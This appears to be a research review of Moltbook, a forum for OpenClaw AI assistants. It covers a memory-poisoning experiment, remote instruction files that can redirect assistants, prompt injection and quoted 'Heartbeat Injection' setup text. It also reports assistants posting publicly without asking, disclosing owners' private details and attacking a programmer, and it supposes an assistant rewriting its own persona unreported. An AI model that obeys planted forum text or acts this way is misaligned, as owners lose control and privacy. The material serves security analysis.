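The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, so that no real assistant would see the material, and connected five assistants running the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. All five used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but each had a different persona file: Cheerful, Bold, Curious, Wise or Skeptical. During a heartbeat, an assistant read a forum post containing one of nine false or misleading claims. Three claims recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted invented financial products with hidden weaknesses,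 and three cited research papers that do not exist. The posts gave the assistant no orders, so the experiment did not test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow.

The researchers then asked for help with a related task, as an owner might. Another copy of Haiku judged whether the answer relied on the claim, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

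In the first experiment, the request came straight after the heartbeat, in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the Bold assistant got 61% of its answers wrong and the Skeptical one 17%. All five assistants averaged about 47%. Agreement in the comments had more influence than the moderator's status. Letting the assistants search the web lowered the average only to about 44%, partly because they didn't always search.

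The next two experiments concerned long-term memory. After the heartbeat the researchers gave the assistant some ordinary tasks and, in most runs, asked it to save what it had learned. They then opened a new session and requested advice. In one experiment the assistant had read a single misleading post. In the other it had browsed a feed where one post in 20 was misleading, and the software's usual trimming of old material was in effect. These are the results without web search:

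| Request to save | Single post: claim saved | Single post: later advice wrong | Feed: claim saved | Feed: later advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Review the session and save to MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The first row is a control. With nothing saved, the assistants never gave the bad advice in a new session. They gave it only when the claim was already in their memory files.

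Zhang and colleagues emphasise the figures of 91% and 76%, but those come from tests that combined the strongest request with a heartbeat aimed at one post. Reading the feed is closer to how an assistant encounters a forum, and there the rate of bad advice was at most 18%, or 11% with web search. That is still far too high for advice about which software is safe to install. A stronger model might do better, and the study used one copied forum and nine prepared claims, so we can't infer a rate for Moltbook from it.

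The zeros should not reassure owners too much either. OpenClaw can save memories without the owner asking, in a silent turn just before it condenses a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe this feature but did not measure its effect separately. Presumably, an assistant could also save a claim from one forum thread this way and repeat it in its own comment a week later, with no link to the source.

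The word "inherently" in the paper's title overstates the case, because an owner can run heartbeats in their own session. This keeps heartbeat content from entering the conversation directly, though the assistant may still be able to write to shared memory files from the separate session. The researchers suggest separating the sessions and recording where each memory came from, but they tested neither measure.

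In February 2026, after the experiments, somebody proposed a fix that would remove quiet heartbeats from the session's transcript, but it would not cover heartbeats that ended in an alert. The developers have since strengthened the connection between background work and conversation. OpenClaw lists carrying silent heartbeat results into the owner's next turn among its August improvements. This is useful because an assistant that detects a cancelled flight at night should still have that information in the morning, but the same connection can also bring forum posts into the conversation.

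### Is a scheduled wake-up initiative?

The timer determines when the model runs, but not what it does. A comment posted at three in the morning therefore shows only that nobody needed to be awake, though many early readers of Moltbook took it to show more. Li (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, argues that regular wake-ups create an "illusion of sociality". That seems right about how regularly an assistant visits the forum, but it doesn't explain why the assistant answers one thread and ignores the next.

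How much the model can choose depends on the text that arrives with the wake-up. If the checklist requires a comment at every visit, the model chooses only the thread and the words. If comments are optional, it can also answer HEARTBEAT_OK and write nothing. The model has the most choice when there is no checklist, particularly with the January prompt, which invited it to look for outstanding tasks. Even then, a message such as "Anything you need?" was not a sign of spontaneous concern, because OpenClaw's developers had suggested checking up on the owner.

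Another feature could have made planned behaviour look even more spontaneous. For a time, the program picked out possible follow-ups from the owner's conversations and raised them at a later heartbeat. An owner who mentioned a job interview on Monday might have received a question about it on Wednesday without asking for a reminder. The developers called this an experiment and removed it in August, according to OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide*. Such a message is hard to classify as planned or spontaneous, because the software had the model look for follow-ups but the model had to recognise that the interview mattered.

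The model can now also influence when it wakes. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes recurring jobs in which the assistant proposes its next run time, within limits the owner sets. If the owner starts a loop in a conversation without naming an interval, the assistant chooses each wait, from one minute to one hour. An assistant watching a slow download might ask to run again in 40 minutes, then in five. The developers added this in the August release, so it cannot explain Moltbook's first wave of posts. In early 2026, an assistant on an ordinary heartbeat could decide to stay silent when it woke, but a setting determined the interval.

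## How does a forum enrol an assistant through a file on the web?

A file on Moltbook's website, skill.md, contained an instruction for assistants to add an entry to their local checklist that would send them to Moltbook. Assistants normally wrote the entry themselves by following this instruction, so Moltbook could recruit members with just a page of text that an assistant could read.

### From a pasted link to a regular visitor

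When Willison looked at the site on 30 January 2026, the homepage displayed a line for owners to copy into a chat with their assistant. It gave the address of skill.md and ended "follow the instructions to join Moltbook". Joining then went like this:

1. The owner sends the line to the assistant, through WhatsApp or any other chat channel.
2. The assistant downloads skill.md and runs the installation commands in it. They create a folder and save four files there: skill.md, the forum checklist, a guide to private messages, and a short file with details such as the skill's version.
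3. The assistant registers an account by sending a request to Moltbook's API. It needs no existing account or password.
4. The assistant receives a secret key and a claim link. It stores the key and sends the link to its owner.
5. The owner opens the link and publishes a post on X to confirm that the assistant is theirs.
6. The assistant adds Moltbook to its local checklist.

The owner can do their part from a phone without ever opening skill.md.

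Anyone who has the key can post as the assistant, so it matters where the assistant keeps it. One place the skill suggested was the assistant's memory. An automatic scanner flagged this in May, according to ClawHub's *Molt Skills* (2026), a page in the registry where OpenClaw users share skills. The scanner recommended a dedicated store for secrets because memory files last for months and can end up in later conversations.

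The post on X ties the account to somebody outside Moltbook and gives the owner a chance to back out, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does afterwards. *Form Without Function* also mentions confirmation by email. The homepage in January listed only the public post, so Moltbook probably added the email step later.

The version of skill.md that Willison copied has the assistant add Moltbook's entry to "HEARTBEAT.md (or equivalent periodic task list)". The words in parentheses opened the forum to assistants that ran on other software.

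After installation, the owner has two files named HEARTBEAT.md. One is the local checklist in the workspace. The other, in the skill's folder, is a copy of the forum checklist saved on the day of joining. The entry in the local checklist directs the assistant to fetch the current forum checklist from the website at every visit instead of using the saved copy.

### What the files contain

Most of skill.md is a manual for the API, with commands for posting, commenting and creating submolts. The forum checklist is a routine for a single visit, which a developer's outline, Glama's *Moltbook*, lists in eight steps. The assistant fetches the file, checks once a day for a new version of the skill, and makes sure its owner has claimed the account. It reads its private messages and then the feed. If 24 hours have passed since its last post, it considers writing another. It then explores the site,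 where it can upvote, comment and follow other accounts. Finally, it contacts its owner if something requires a person, such as a request for a private conversation, a controversial mention or a problem with the account.

*Form Without Function* compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's files from 30 January to 5 March 2026. Twenty-seven were copies of skill.md, 12 of the forum checklist, and two of a rules file that Moltbook introduced during that period. The text in these files influences an assistant in several different ways:

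| Kind of text | Example | If the assistant ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Fetch the forum checklist and follow it | The visit does not happen |
| Suggestion | "be the friend who shows up" | Nothing |
| Example code | A sample post addressed to m/general | The post can go to another submolt |
| Server limit | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | The server can refuse the extra comments |

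The suggestions included upvoting helpful posts, correcting wrong ones and welcoming newcomers. These were not steps in the checklist for a visit, so an assistant could complete the checklist without doing any of them.

The sample code, though only an example, probably influenced where assistants posted. Every sample post in the archived copies was addressed to m/general, and a model that writes a request from a sample often changes only the text. That submolt received 63% of all posts, but most of them were automated cryptocurrency posts, so the samples explain only part of the imbalance.

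A server limit applies even to an assistant that has never read about it. Moltbook introduced comment limits on 31 January, three days after launch. On 8 February it limited new accounts to three posts, 20 comments and one new submolt in their first 24 hours.

It isn't always clear whether the server enforces a rule in skill.md or the file only tells assistants to follow it. From 14 February, skill.md included the line "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." *Form Without Function* calls this a content filter, but the line it quotes is an instruction in a text file. Unless the server also checked the posts, the rule depended on assistants reading and obeying it.

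Two larger revisions followed. On 25 February, Moltbook added its puzzle for new posts and relaxed its advice to "be VERY selective" about following other accounts. Around 1 March, it replaced the eight-step checklist with a four-step one whose top priority was replying to activity on the assistant's own posts. The new text also included "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", nearly the opposite of the earlier prompt to consider posting after 24 hours. Daily posts fell by about half.

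*Form Without Function* treats upvoting as missing from the checklist until the March revision, but Glama's outline already includes it. The outline is a summary and may have merged the checklist with advice from skill.md, so the archived copies are better evidence on this point.

### Every four hours or every 30 minutes?

Accounts differ on how often assistants visited Moltbook. The entry that Willison copied on 30 January has the heading "Moltbook (every 4+ hours)", and Weidener and colleagues, writing in February, also put the interval at about four hours. But Schlicht told NBC News on 30 January that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* dates the change from four hours to 30 minutes to 5 February, six days after that interview. The copy that ClawHub scanned in May still had the 30-minute wording.

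Schlicht may have been loosely describing the half-hourly heartbeat as checking Moltbook, because at each one the assistant read a local checklist that included Moltbook, even if its next visit wasn't due for hours. Owners could also edit the entry to allow more frequent visits, and Schlicht may have had their assistants in mind. The text of the file is better evidence than the remark of what the standard instructions were in the first week.

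*Form Without Function* says that agents fetch the checklist every 30 minutes from the day they join, but its own list of changes shows that this wording first appeared in February.

The edit on 5 February did not necessarily change how often existing members checked Moltbook. By then the four-hour rule was in the local checklist on each owner's machine, where Moltbook could not edit it directly. An assistant that fetched the new text would still have had to notice the new interval and update its checklist. Some assistants may have switched within hours, while others may have stayed on the old schedule for weeks.

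An assistant that follows the 30-minute rule literally visits 24 times a day, not 48, if it wakes every half hour and records each visit two minutes after waking. Only 28 minutes have passed at the next heartbeat, so it skips that one and visits once an hour. The four-hour rule delays visits in the same way and gives about five a day.

### Why the model follows a file it has just downloaded

A language model may follow instructions in a web page that a browser would only display, because the owner's messages, the software's instructions and the downloaded page all reach the model as text in one context window. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt.

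The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent it by marking the form's contents as data, which the database never runs. Developers can also label text for a language model, and they train models to resist instructions found in web pages. But whether a model follows an instruction still depends on how it interprets the text each time, and it can make mistakes. In January, Willison thought the newest models were better at refusing malicious instructions but still far from guaranteed safe.

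*SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, notes that a skill can influence the model as soon as its text enters the context window, whereas an ordinary software component runs when another program calls it. Security tools built to inspect code may also miss a harmful sentence in plain English.

On Moltbook, the assistant also had good reason to obey. Its owner had told it to follow skill.md, which led it to add an entry to its local checklist to fetch the forum's checklist file and follow it. The heartbeat prompt then instructed the assistant to follow its local checklist strictly. An assistant that treated the forum's file as untrusted text would have been ignoring its owner's request. This differs from prompt injection because the owner had authorised the visits.

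The model can still refuse individual steps. If the forum checklist included a request for the owner's passwords, a well-trained model should decline. It would have no such reason to refuse "reply to comments on your posts first", so Moltbook's operators could change the assistant's ordinary behaviour with very little resistance.

### How a remote file differs from an installed program

An ordinary program changes when somebody installs an update. Developers can also use a lock file, which records the exact version of every component so that nothing changes unnoticed. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), skill developers publish their work without lock files or the automatic checks that keep versions with known vulnerabilities out of established software libraries.

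Moltbook's checklist was looser still, because a new version took effect at each assistant's next visit with nothing to install. The fetched text might survive in a session transcript, but the owner would have to look for it. *Form Without Function* had to rely on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which had only 12 copies of the checklist from a five-week period, so the March revision has only an approximate date. The archive would not include a short-lived edit made between two copies, and it could not show whether the server gave different text to different visitors.

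Moltbook's file could change as easily as a web page, and the program that read it could run commands on the owner's machine. A browser, by contrast, keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. Many installed programs also update themselves, but those updates usually come from a company whose product the owner chose to install.

Willison warned about this arrangement on 30 January, describing it as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours". He hoped that the site's owner would never pull the rug or have the site compromised. A "rug pull" is a cryptocurrency term for a sudden betrayal by the people who run a project. A dishonest operator or an intruder could have reached thousands of assistants within hours by putting a new instruction in the file.

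The next day, 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent's account on Moltbook. In March, Meta bought the site, and assistants that kept their old entry were then fetching instructions from a different company. Neither event was an attack through the checklist, and none of the six changes that *Form Without Function* identified was hostile. The paper's archived copies end on 5 March, five days before the sale.

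Automated scanners found the same weakness. skills.sh's *moltbook* (2026), a listing of the skill, displays a failing grade from the security company Socket, dated 13 February. Socket found no malicious code, but warned that an attacker who altered the remote files might be able to run code or act without permission. (It labelled the alert "Obfuscated File", although it explained that nothing in the file was obfuscated.) In May, ClawHub marked its copy for review instead of failing it. It warned that the skill gives text from a remote address authority over the assistant's future behaviour, and that this text was not part of the package it had examined. A scan of skill.md therefore cannot show what the assistant will later read from that address.

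Some Moltbook posts also raised the problem. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints one from 30 January whose title calls skill.md "an unsigned binary", meaning a program with no proof of who made it. The post described a scan of 286 skills in OpenClaw's registry that had found one stealing passwords and keys while posing as a weather tool. It proposed signed skills, lists of the permissions each skill needs, and a record of who had checked each one. These measures would help against impostors, but a signature would do little about Willison's concern, because the forum's legitimate operator could also sign a harmful new version.

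### What did the owner agree to?

A reasonable argument for Moltbook's design is that anyone who could send a chat message could join, and the same file worked for any assistant able to read it and use the API. Earlier systems with tighter controls were much less popular. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT from 2023. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication, users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time, and a plugin could perform only the operations on its published list. Writing a plugin took programming skill, few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024.

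Remote instructions also let Moltbook fix mistakes quickly. When assistants were posting too much, the operators could change the checklist once instead of asking tens of thousands of people to make an update. The file was in plain English, so owners could read it more easily than an ordinary app's code. Owners had also consented at the start by sending the link and then publicly claiming the account.

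The weak point is how long that consent lasts. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in skills generally, in which the user approves a skill once and it can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the gap by running working ransomware through a skill. An owner who joined Moltbook also approved text that had not yet been written, whereas the contents of the ransomware package were fixed when the user approved it.

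Joining a forum implies accepting some predictable changes, such as tighter spam rules and new features, so the comment limits and the cryptocurrency ban fall well within what an owner agreed to. The change of interval is more doubtful. An owner who read skill.md in January agreed to about five visits a day, and might have been paying for 24 a week later. Instructions unrelated to the forum, such as searching the owner's email, would clearly fall outside the agreement. But the entry in the local checklist set none of these limits, so how far the assistant went depended on the model.

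Owners were also unlikely to hear about changes to the file. Websites often email users when they revise their terms, but on Moltbook the assistant read the new text, and Glama's outline did not include a change of instructions among the reasons to contact the owner. An owner could have found out by asking the assistant or rereading the file, though few people would think to do either.

ClawHub's scanner recommended two remedies. One was to require the owner's approval before every post, comment or vote, which would restore control but end unattended posting, the main attraction for many owners. The other was to review the remote files before use and keep a fixed copy. This would have been easy, since the owner only had to point the entry to the checklist already saved in the skill's folder. But an assistant using files saved in January would have had no instructions for the puzzle that Moltbook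 introduced in February, and its posts might have stayed hidden.

A better compromise would be for the assistant to keep using the saved copy until its owner had seen the changes and accepted them. Moltbook's files already carried version numbers, so this would have taken little extra work.

### Other sites that recruited in the same way

Moltpad, another site for agents, used almost the same procedure. Molt Directory, a catalogue of skills, reproduces Moltpad's setup instructions under the heading "Heartbeat Injection". They begin "IMMEDIATE ACTION REQUIRED ON FIRST INSTALL" and require the assistant to add Moltpad to its HEARTBEAT.md to become "an autonomous member of the community". The entry added to that file has the assistant return every four hours or more, fetch the site's checklist and follow it.

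Moltpad also automated updates. At each visit, the assistant compared its version of the skill with the one on the website and reinstalled it if the website's was newer. Moltpad's operators could therefore replace the files on the owner's disk, as well as the checklist on their own server, without the owner's approval.

Many similar sites had opened by February. Zhang and colleagues mention Moltiverse, a directory with more than 50 destinations for agents. Their examples include 4claw and AgentChan, modelled on the anonymous forum 4chan; MoltX and Clawk, modelled on X; and MoltOverflow, a version of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. They don't describe how each site signed up its members, so Moltpad is the clearest second example of how a forum enrols assistants.

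Assistants on Moltbook also came across many links to other skills. *Form Without Function* found that 48% of all links in the posts and comments it collected led to ClawHub. The paper counts ClawHub as part of Moltbook's own infrastructure, but it is OpenClaw's skill registry. Much of the linking looks like spam, and it is unclear how many assistants installed anything they found this way.

Each forum that recruited this way added an entry to the local checklist. An owner whose assistant had joined both Moltbook and Moltpad was relying on two outside operators, either of whom could change what the assistant did at its next visit.

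## How do the owner's persona and memory files shape what the assistant says in public?

An assistant following Moltbook's checklist opened a thread and considered commenting, but the checklist contained nothing about who the assistant was or whom it worked for. That information came from the text files in the owner's workspace, most of which OpenClaw adds to the system prompt before the model writes anything.

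### From a first conversation to a public comment

A new workspace contains a file called BOOTSTRAP.md, which the assistant follows once and then deletes. An early version of OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* suggests the opening line "Hey. I just came online. Who am I? Who are you?" The owner and the assistant then agree on a name, a nature (the template allows for something "weirder" than an AI assistant), a way of speaking and an emoji. The assistant writes the answers into IDENTITY.md, USER.md and SOUL.md, according to OpenClaw's *Agent Bootstrapping*. An owner can therefore change what the model receives at every later forum visit without opening a file, for example by typing "be sarcastic, and I trade crypto for a living" during this first conversation.

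Not every owner has this conversation. In OpenClaw's current template, the assistant handles the owner's first request before the introductions, which it saves for a quiet moment. An owner who always has another task ready may never get to them.

After the first run, OpenClaw loads IDENTITY.md into every session along with SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md. It recommends using SOUL.md for tone, opinions, humour and bluntness. Current versions shorten USER.md if it exceeds 4,000 characters and the other files if they exceed 20,000, so part of a very long persona file never reaches the model.

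The assistant has to search for daily notes older than yesterday's. The default AGENTS.md, which *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reprints, restricts MEMORY.md to the private main session for security, because the file contains personal details that strangers shouldn't see.

That rule protects the owner in a group chat but does much less on Moltbook, because heartbeats normally run in the main session. The rule depends on who is in the conversation, not on where the assistant's text will end up.

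### Whose voice does an unedited file give?

OpenClaw's default persona file, the *SOUL.md template*, already has a strong character. It begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and includes the instruction "Have opinions", with the explanation that an assistant without a personality is just a search engine with extra steps. In early March 2026, Wieczorek described a default file with the same instruction, so assistants were probably using this text, or something close to it, during Moltbook's first weeks.

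Much of that voice comes from Steinberger. On 21 December 2025, five weeks before Moltbook opened, he rewrote the default files in a change titled "Give workspace templates actual personality". In his note on the change, preserved in OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md* (2025), he wrote that new agents should start "with spark, not corporate drone energy". If an owner left SOUL.md alone and their assistant picked an argument about consciousness, it was following Steinberger's instruction to have opinions, though the opinion itself came from the model.

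An edited file may not contain the owner's words either. OpenClaw offers a prompt that owners can paste into a chat to have the assistant rewrite its own SOUL.md. The first change it lists is "You have opinions now. Strong ones." An owner who uses this prompt only approves text that the model wrote from the OpenClaw developers' idea.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook by the security company 10a Labs, calls the agents "directed personas" with "delegated agency" because human-written files determine what they believe, how they communicate and which topics they take up. This usefully corrects the idea that the agents invented their own personas. But if an owner never edited SOUL.md, the human who wrote it was someone else. The study also counts MEMORY.md among the human-written files, although the assistant normally writes most of it.

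The default files also contain rules that fit badly with unattended posting. Under AGENTS.md, an assistant should ask before posting publicly, and the spring 2026 version of SOUL.md adds that it should ask before acting externally when in doubt. Assistants posted on Moltbook at night anyway, presumably because they treated the owner's original instruction to join as permission for everything that followed. The current SOUL.md is more precise: the assistant should check before public actions "nobody asked for".

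### When an assistant rewrites its own persona

OpenClaw's template ends by telling the assistant, "This file is yours to evolve." Under the default AGENTS.md, the assistant should also update its operating rules when it learns a lesson. An assistant with permission to write to these files can therefore change its own future instructions.

Suppose that during a heartbeat, an assistant reads several popular posts praising bluntness and adds "don't soften criticism" to SOUL.md. In the next session, it gives the new line the same weight as anything the owner wrote, and its comments become harsher. They attract more replies, which the assistant records in its daily notes as a success. A few days later it reads those notes and strengthens the line. Each edit is small and has a reason, but the owner never asked for a harsh assistant. A change provoked by an attacker's planted text would last in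 the same way.

The main safeguard is another instruction, that the assistant should tell the owner about any change to SOUL.md. This safeguard is weak during a heartbeat because the gateway may discard the report along with the HEARTBEAT_OK marker.

OpenClaw sets up Git, a system for tracking changes to files, in new workspaces on machines that have it installed. If the owner or the assistant regularly saves versions, the owner can see when each sentence of the persona appeared. People without access to the machine can't see this history, so a Moltbook post in which an assistant describes rewriting its persona is weak evidence that it did.

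### The Columbia experiment

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* provides the best evidence that these files affect public writing. For the study, researchers at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026. Every agent had the same seven-step local checklist and ran about 400 sessions. One control agent kept the default files and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. Of the other twelve, four had a new SOUL.md, four used a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md.

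The four personas were designed to be very different. Oracle spoke rarely and cryptically, Explainer spelled out every idea in full, Contrarian challenged any consensus, and Mirror adopted the tone of whoever it was talking to. The extra rules gave an agent either full freedom to act or orders to be cautious, with or without memory files.

The researchers measured the average length of posts and comments and counted the submolts where each agent was active. They also counted question marks and phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree", "however" and "but". The table gives both as rates per 100 sentences.

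| Agent | What the researchers changed | Words per post or comment | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Persona | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
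| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Maverick | Rules: free, with memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, with memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

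The researchers call personality the dominant influence on behaviour. The Explainer persona wrote 28 times as many words per contribution as the Oracle persona, and the Contrarian persona disagreed about three times as often as the control.

Much of that dominance depends on Oracle, whose file included "Never ask questions" and a preference for one precise sentence over a paragraph. Its zero questions and nine-word comments are what following those instructions would produce. Without Oracle, the longest average comment length among the personas is about 3.1 times the shortest. Among the four replacement models, the ratio is 2.3, so an owner who switches from GPT to Opus may change the length of their assistant's comments nearly as much as one who rewrites the persona.

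The extra rules had less effect on length, and the agents did not always follow them. Ghost's file called for short responses and caution about joining new submolts, but Ghost wrote the longest contributions of the four agents and was active in eleven submolts, more than any other agent. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits and so explores more widely. Ghost and Sentinel fit that explanation, but Drifter, which had no memory, visited fewer submolts than Maverick, which had memory. Because there was only one agent for each combination of settings, chance is at least as good an explanation.

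The whole experiment used one agent per condition, so there is no way to tell how much two identical agents would have differed. The large difference between Oracle and Explainer is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between 84 and 92 words could easily be noise. The agents also weren't fully independent, because the Sonnet and GPT agents found each other on Moltbook and had a conversation.

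The wording of the wake-up message also favoured the persona file. The control and the four persona agents were told to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", an instruction that an ordinary heartbeat does not include. Agents with a different model were told to engage with the platform, and those with extra rules were told to follow AGENTS.md. The personas can therefore be compared fairly with the control, but the other two groups differ from it in both setup and instructions. The four replacement models' higher rate of disagreement, for instance, might be partly due to the message.

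In the "no memory" condition, Ghost and Drifter may still have had earlier visits in their context, because the researchers wiped the memory files between sessions but OpenClaw kept one continuous conversation per agent. The researchers also denied all thirteen agents permission to edit SOUL.md, citing the case of an agent that published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh. The results therefore apply to fixed personas and can't show how quickly a persona drifts.

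The paper does not report how many posts and comments each agent made, so it is unclear whether Oracle followed its persona, which allowed one contribution per long session, or the shared checklist, which had it look for three posts and comment. The experiment is good evidence that a persona file can change how an assistant writes, but it does not show whether the file changes how often the assistant posts.

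### Do assistants write like their owners?

Owners connect their X accounts when they claim an assistant, so researchers can compare owners with their assistants without seeing any private files. Two studies did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Form Without Function* compared owners' profile descriptions on X with their assistants' profiles on Moltbook and found an average overlap of 1.9%. The measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. For example, "Founder building crypto tools in Berlin" and "Helpful AI assistant for a founder" share one word out of 11, or about 9%. Words like "founder" and "crypto" were common in owners' profiles, while "helpful" and "AI assistant" were common in assistants' profiles. The paper concludes that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity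 and instead invent a new one.

In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 assistants with their owners and compared their writing, using 44,588 Moltbook posts from the site's first week and up to ten recent tweets per owner. They scored each side on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood, and style.

The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each of 43 features. For cryptocurrency, for example, they ranked the owners by how often each mentioned it, ranked the assistants the same way, and measured how well the two orders agreed. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. The correlation was statistically significant for 37 features, and all 37 exceeded the correlations from pairing assistants with owners at random.

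However, the correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067. The two strongest were 0.174 for the use of capital letters and 0.166 for cryptocurrency, while the correlation for words expressing joy was essentially zero. Even for cryptocurrency, the owners' ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the assistants' ranking. Luo and colleagues point out that ten tweets are a poor sample of a person, which would make the measured correlations weaker than the true ones. They also compare their results with a benchmark of 0.10 to 0.15 for one person's style on two platforms, but the work they cite for it studied dialogue in film scripts.

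Both sets of numbers can be right, because an assistant may share hardly any words with its owner and still differ from other assistants in the same direction as its owner differs from other people. On a mood scale from −1 to 1, the assistants averaged 0.45 and the owners 0.13. A gloomy owner's assistant can therefore sound much more cheerful than its owner but still be gloomier than most assistants. This pattern shows up in a rank correlation but not in the word overlap between two short profiles.

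Most owners' X profiles also contained nothing for an assistant to inherit. *Form Without Function* found that 71.1% of owners had no description and a default picture. Assistants' own profiles had little in common with their posts either, with an average overlap of 2.3%. The default files may have encouraged assistants to differ from their owners, since SOUL.md and AGENTS.md both include the instruction that the assistant is not its owner's voice in group settings.

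Shared language could explain some of the similarity that Luo and colleagues found between owners and their assistants. They removed non-Latin characters before measuring most features. If an owner and their assistant both write in Japanese, the remaining text is mostly names and abbreviations such as "AI", which contain many capitals. About a fifth of the Moltbook posts in another large collection were not in English, so shared language could have inflated the correlation for capital letters, the strongest of the 43.

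It is harder to establish how the similarity got into the posts. Luo and colleagues think it most likely came from everyday contact between owner and assistant. They found that 33 of the 37 relationships also held among assistants with no profile description, and that owner-assistant pairs who were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others. The first result is weak evidence, because the assistant writes the description when it registers, and one without a description could still have a detailed SOUL.md. (*Form Without Function*, which covers a longer period, found descriptions on 94% of profiles, compared with about half in Luo's sample.) The second result could come from everyday contact, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that we would also expect it if the owner had written one thorough persona file.

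OpenClaw also blurs the distinction between configuration and everyday contact. The first conversation ends with the assistant writing to SOUL.md and USER.md, and later conversations add to its memory files. An owner who talks about bitcoin every day will eventually have a workspace full of notes about bitcoin, even if they never configured anything. Some owners may also have told their assistants what to post, which would produce the same resemblance without the files. As a rough test for human control, the researchers removed the fifth of accounts with the most irregular posting times, and 32 of the 37 relationships remained.

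Luo and colleagues found more direct signs of the owners by using a language model to search the posts for personal information about them that was not in the assistant's public description. The model found such information in 14% of posts, written by 34.6% of the assistants. Most of it concerned the owner's work, followed by location. Health appeared in only 2.4% of those posts, but these included specific diagnoses. Human reviewers rejected 12% of a sample of the model's findings, and the assistants may have invented some of the remaining details.

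Assistants that wrote more like their owners were slightly more likely to reveal something. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of disclosure. This fits the idea that private notes and chat history influence both style and content, but the researchers could not see what any assistant had in its context. The default SOUL.md of spring 2026 included the line "Private things stay private. Period." If most of these assistants had a similar line in January, it did not prevent these disclosures.

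### The files as a source of topics

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* concludes that identity files, behavioural instructions and the structure of the context window mainly determine what agents write. The study collected 361,605 posts from Moltbook's first three weeks and inspected how OpenClaw assembles the text that the model receives.

The software shows which texts reach the model, but measuring how much each one matters takes an experiment that changes one text and keeps the rest the same. The Columbia researchers did this for SOUL.md. They mostly measured style, so the files' influence on topics is less certain.

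Moltbook's topics were less strange than its reputation suggests. Of the substantive English posts that the researchers could assign to a topic, 62.9% were about the outside world and 21.3% were about being an AI. Science and technology was the largest subject area, followed by economics and finance. One researcher, with help from a language model, classified a sample of 300 posts and found that 103 were about the agent's own work. We'd expect this from an assistant whose daily notes and recent conversation are mostly about jobs for its owner.

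Agents also wrote a great deal about memory. When 10a Labs grouped 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each, the largest group was long-term memory, with 294 posts. *Autoreflection* cites one from 30 January by an agent called Ronin, titled "Every summary is a funeral". The title refers to what an agent loses when it condenses its history.

The default files could easily have prompted assistants to post about memory and persistence. SOUL.md contains the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files *are* your memory", and AGENTS.md compares BOOTSTRAP.md to a birth certificate. An assistant with unedited files therefore has text about waking, forgetting and persisting in its context every time it visits the forum, even if its owner has no interest in the subject. In the Columbia experiment, the Sonnet and GPT agents, which belonged to researchers and had the default persona, discussed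 whether recalling a memory changes it.

The agents' posts about memory had other sources too. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of worry about memory and death, and *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* attributes the agents' existential distress to this. The forum's feed was another source, since an assistant that reads several posts about memory is likely to write one itself. To separate these influences, researchers would have to remove the lines about memory from some assistants' files and compare what the assistants posted. The four Columbia personas came close to this test because their new SOUL.md files left those lines out. However, they kept the default AGENTS.md, which also contains the statement that the agent wakes up fresh each session, and the researchers recorded which submolts the agents used but not what they wrote about.

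## What can these assistants reach, and how exposed are they?

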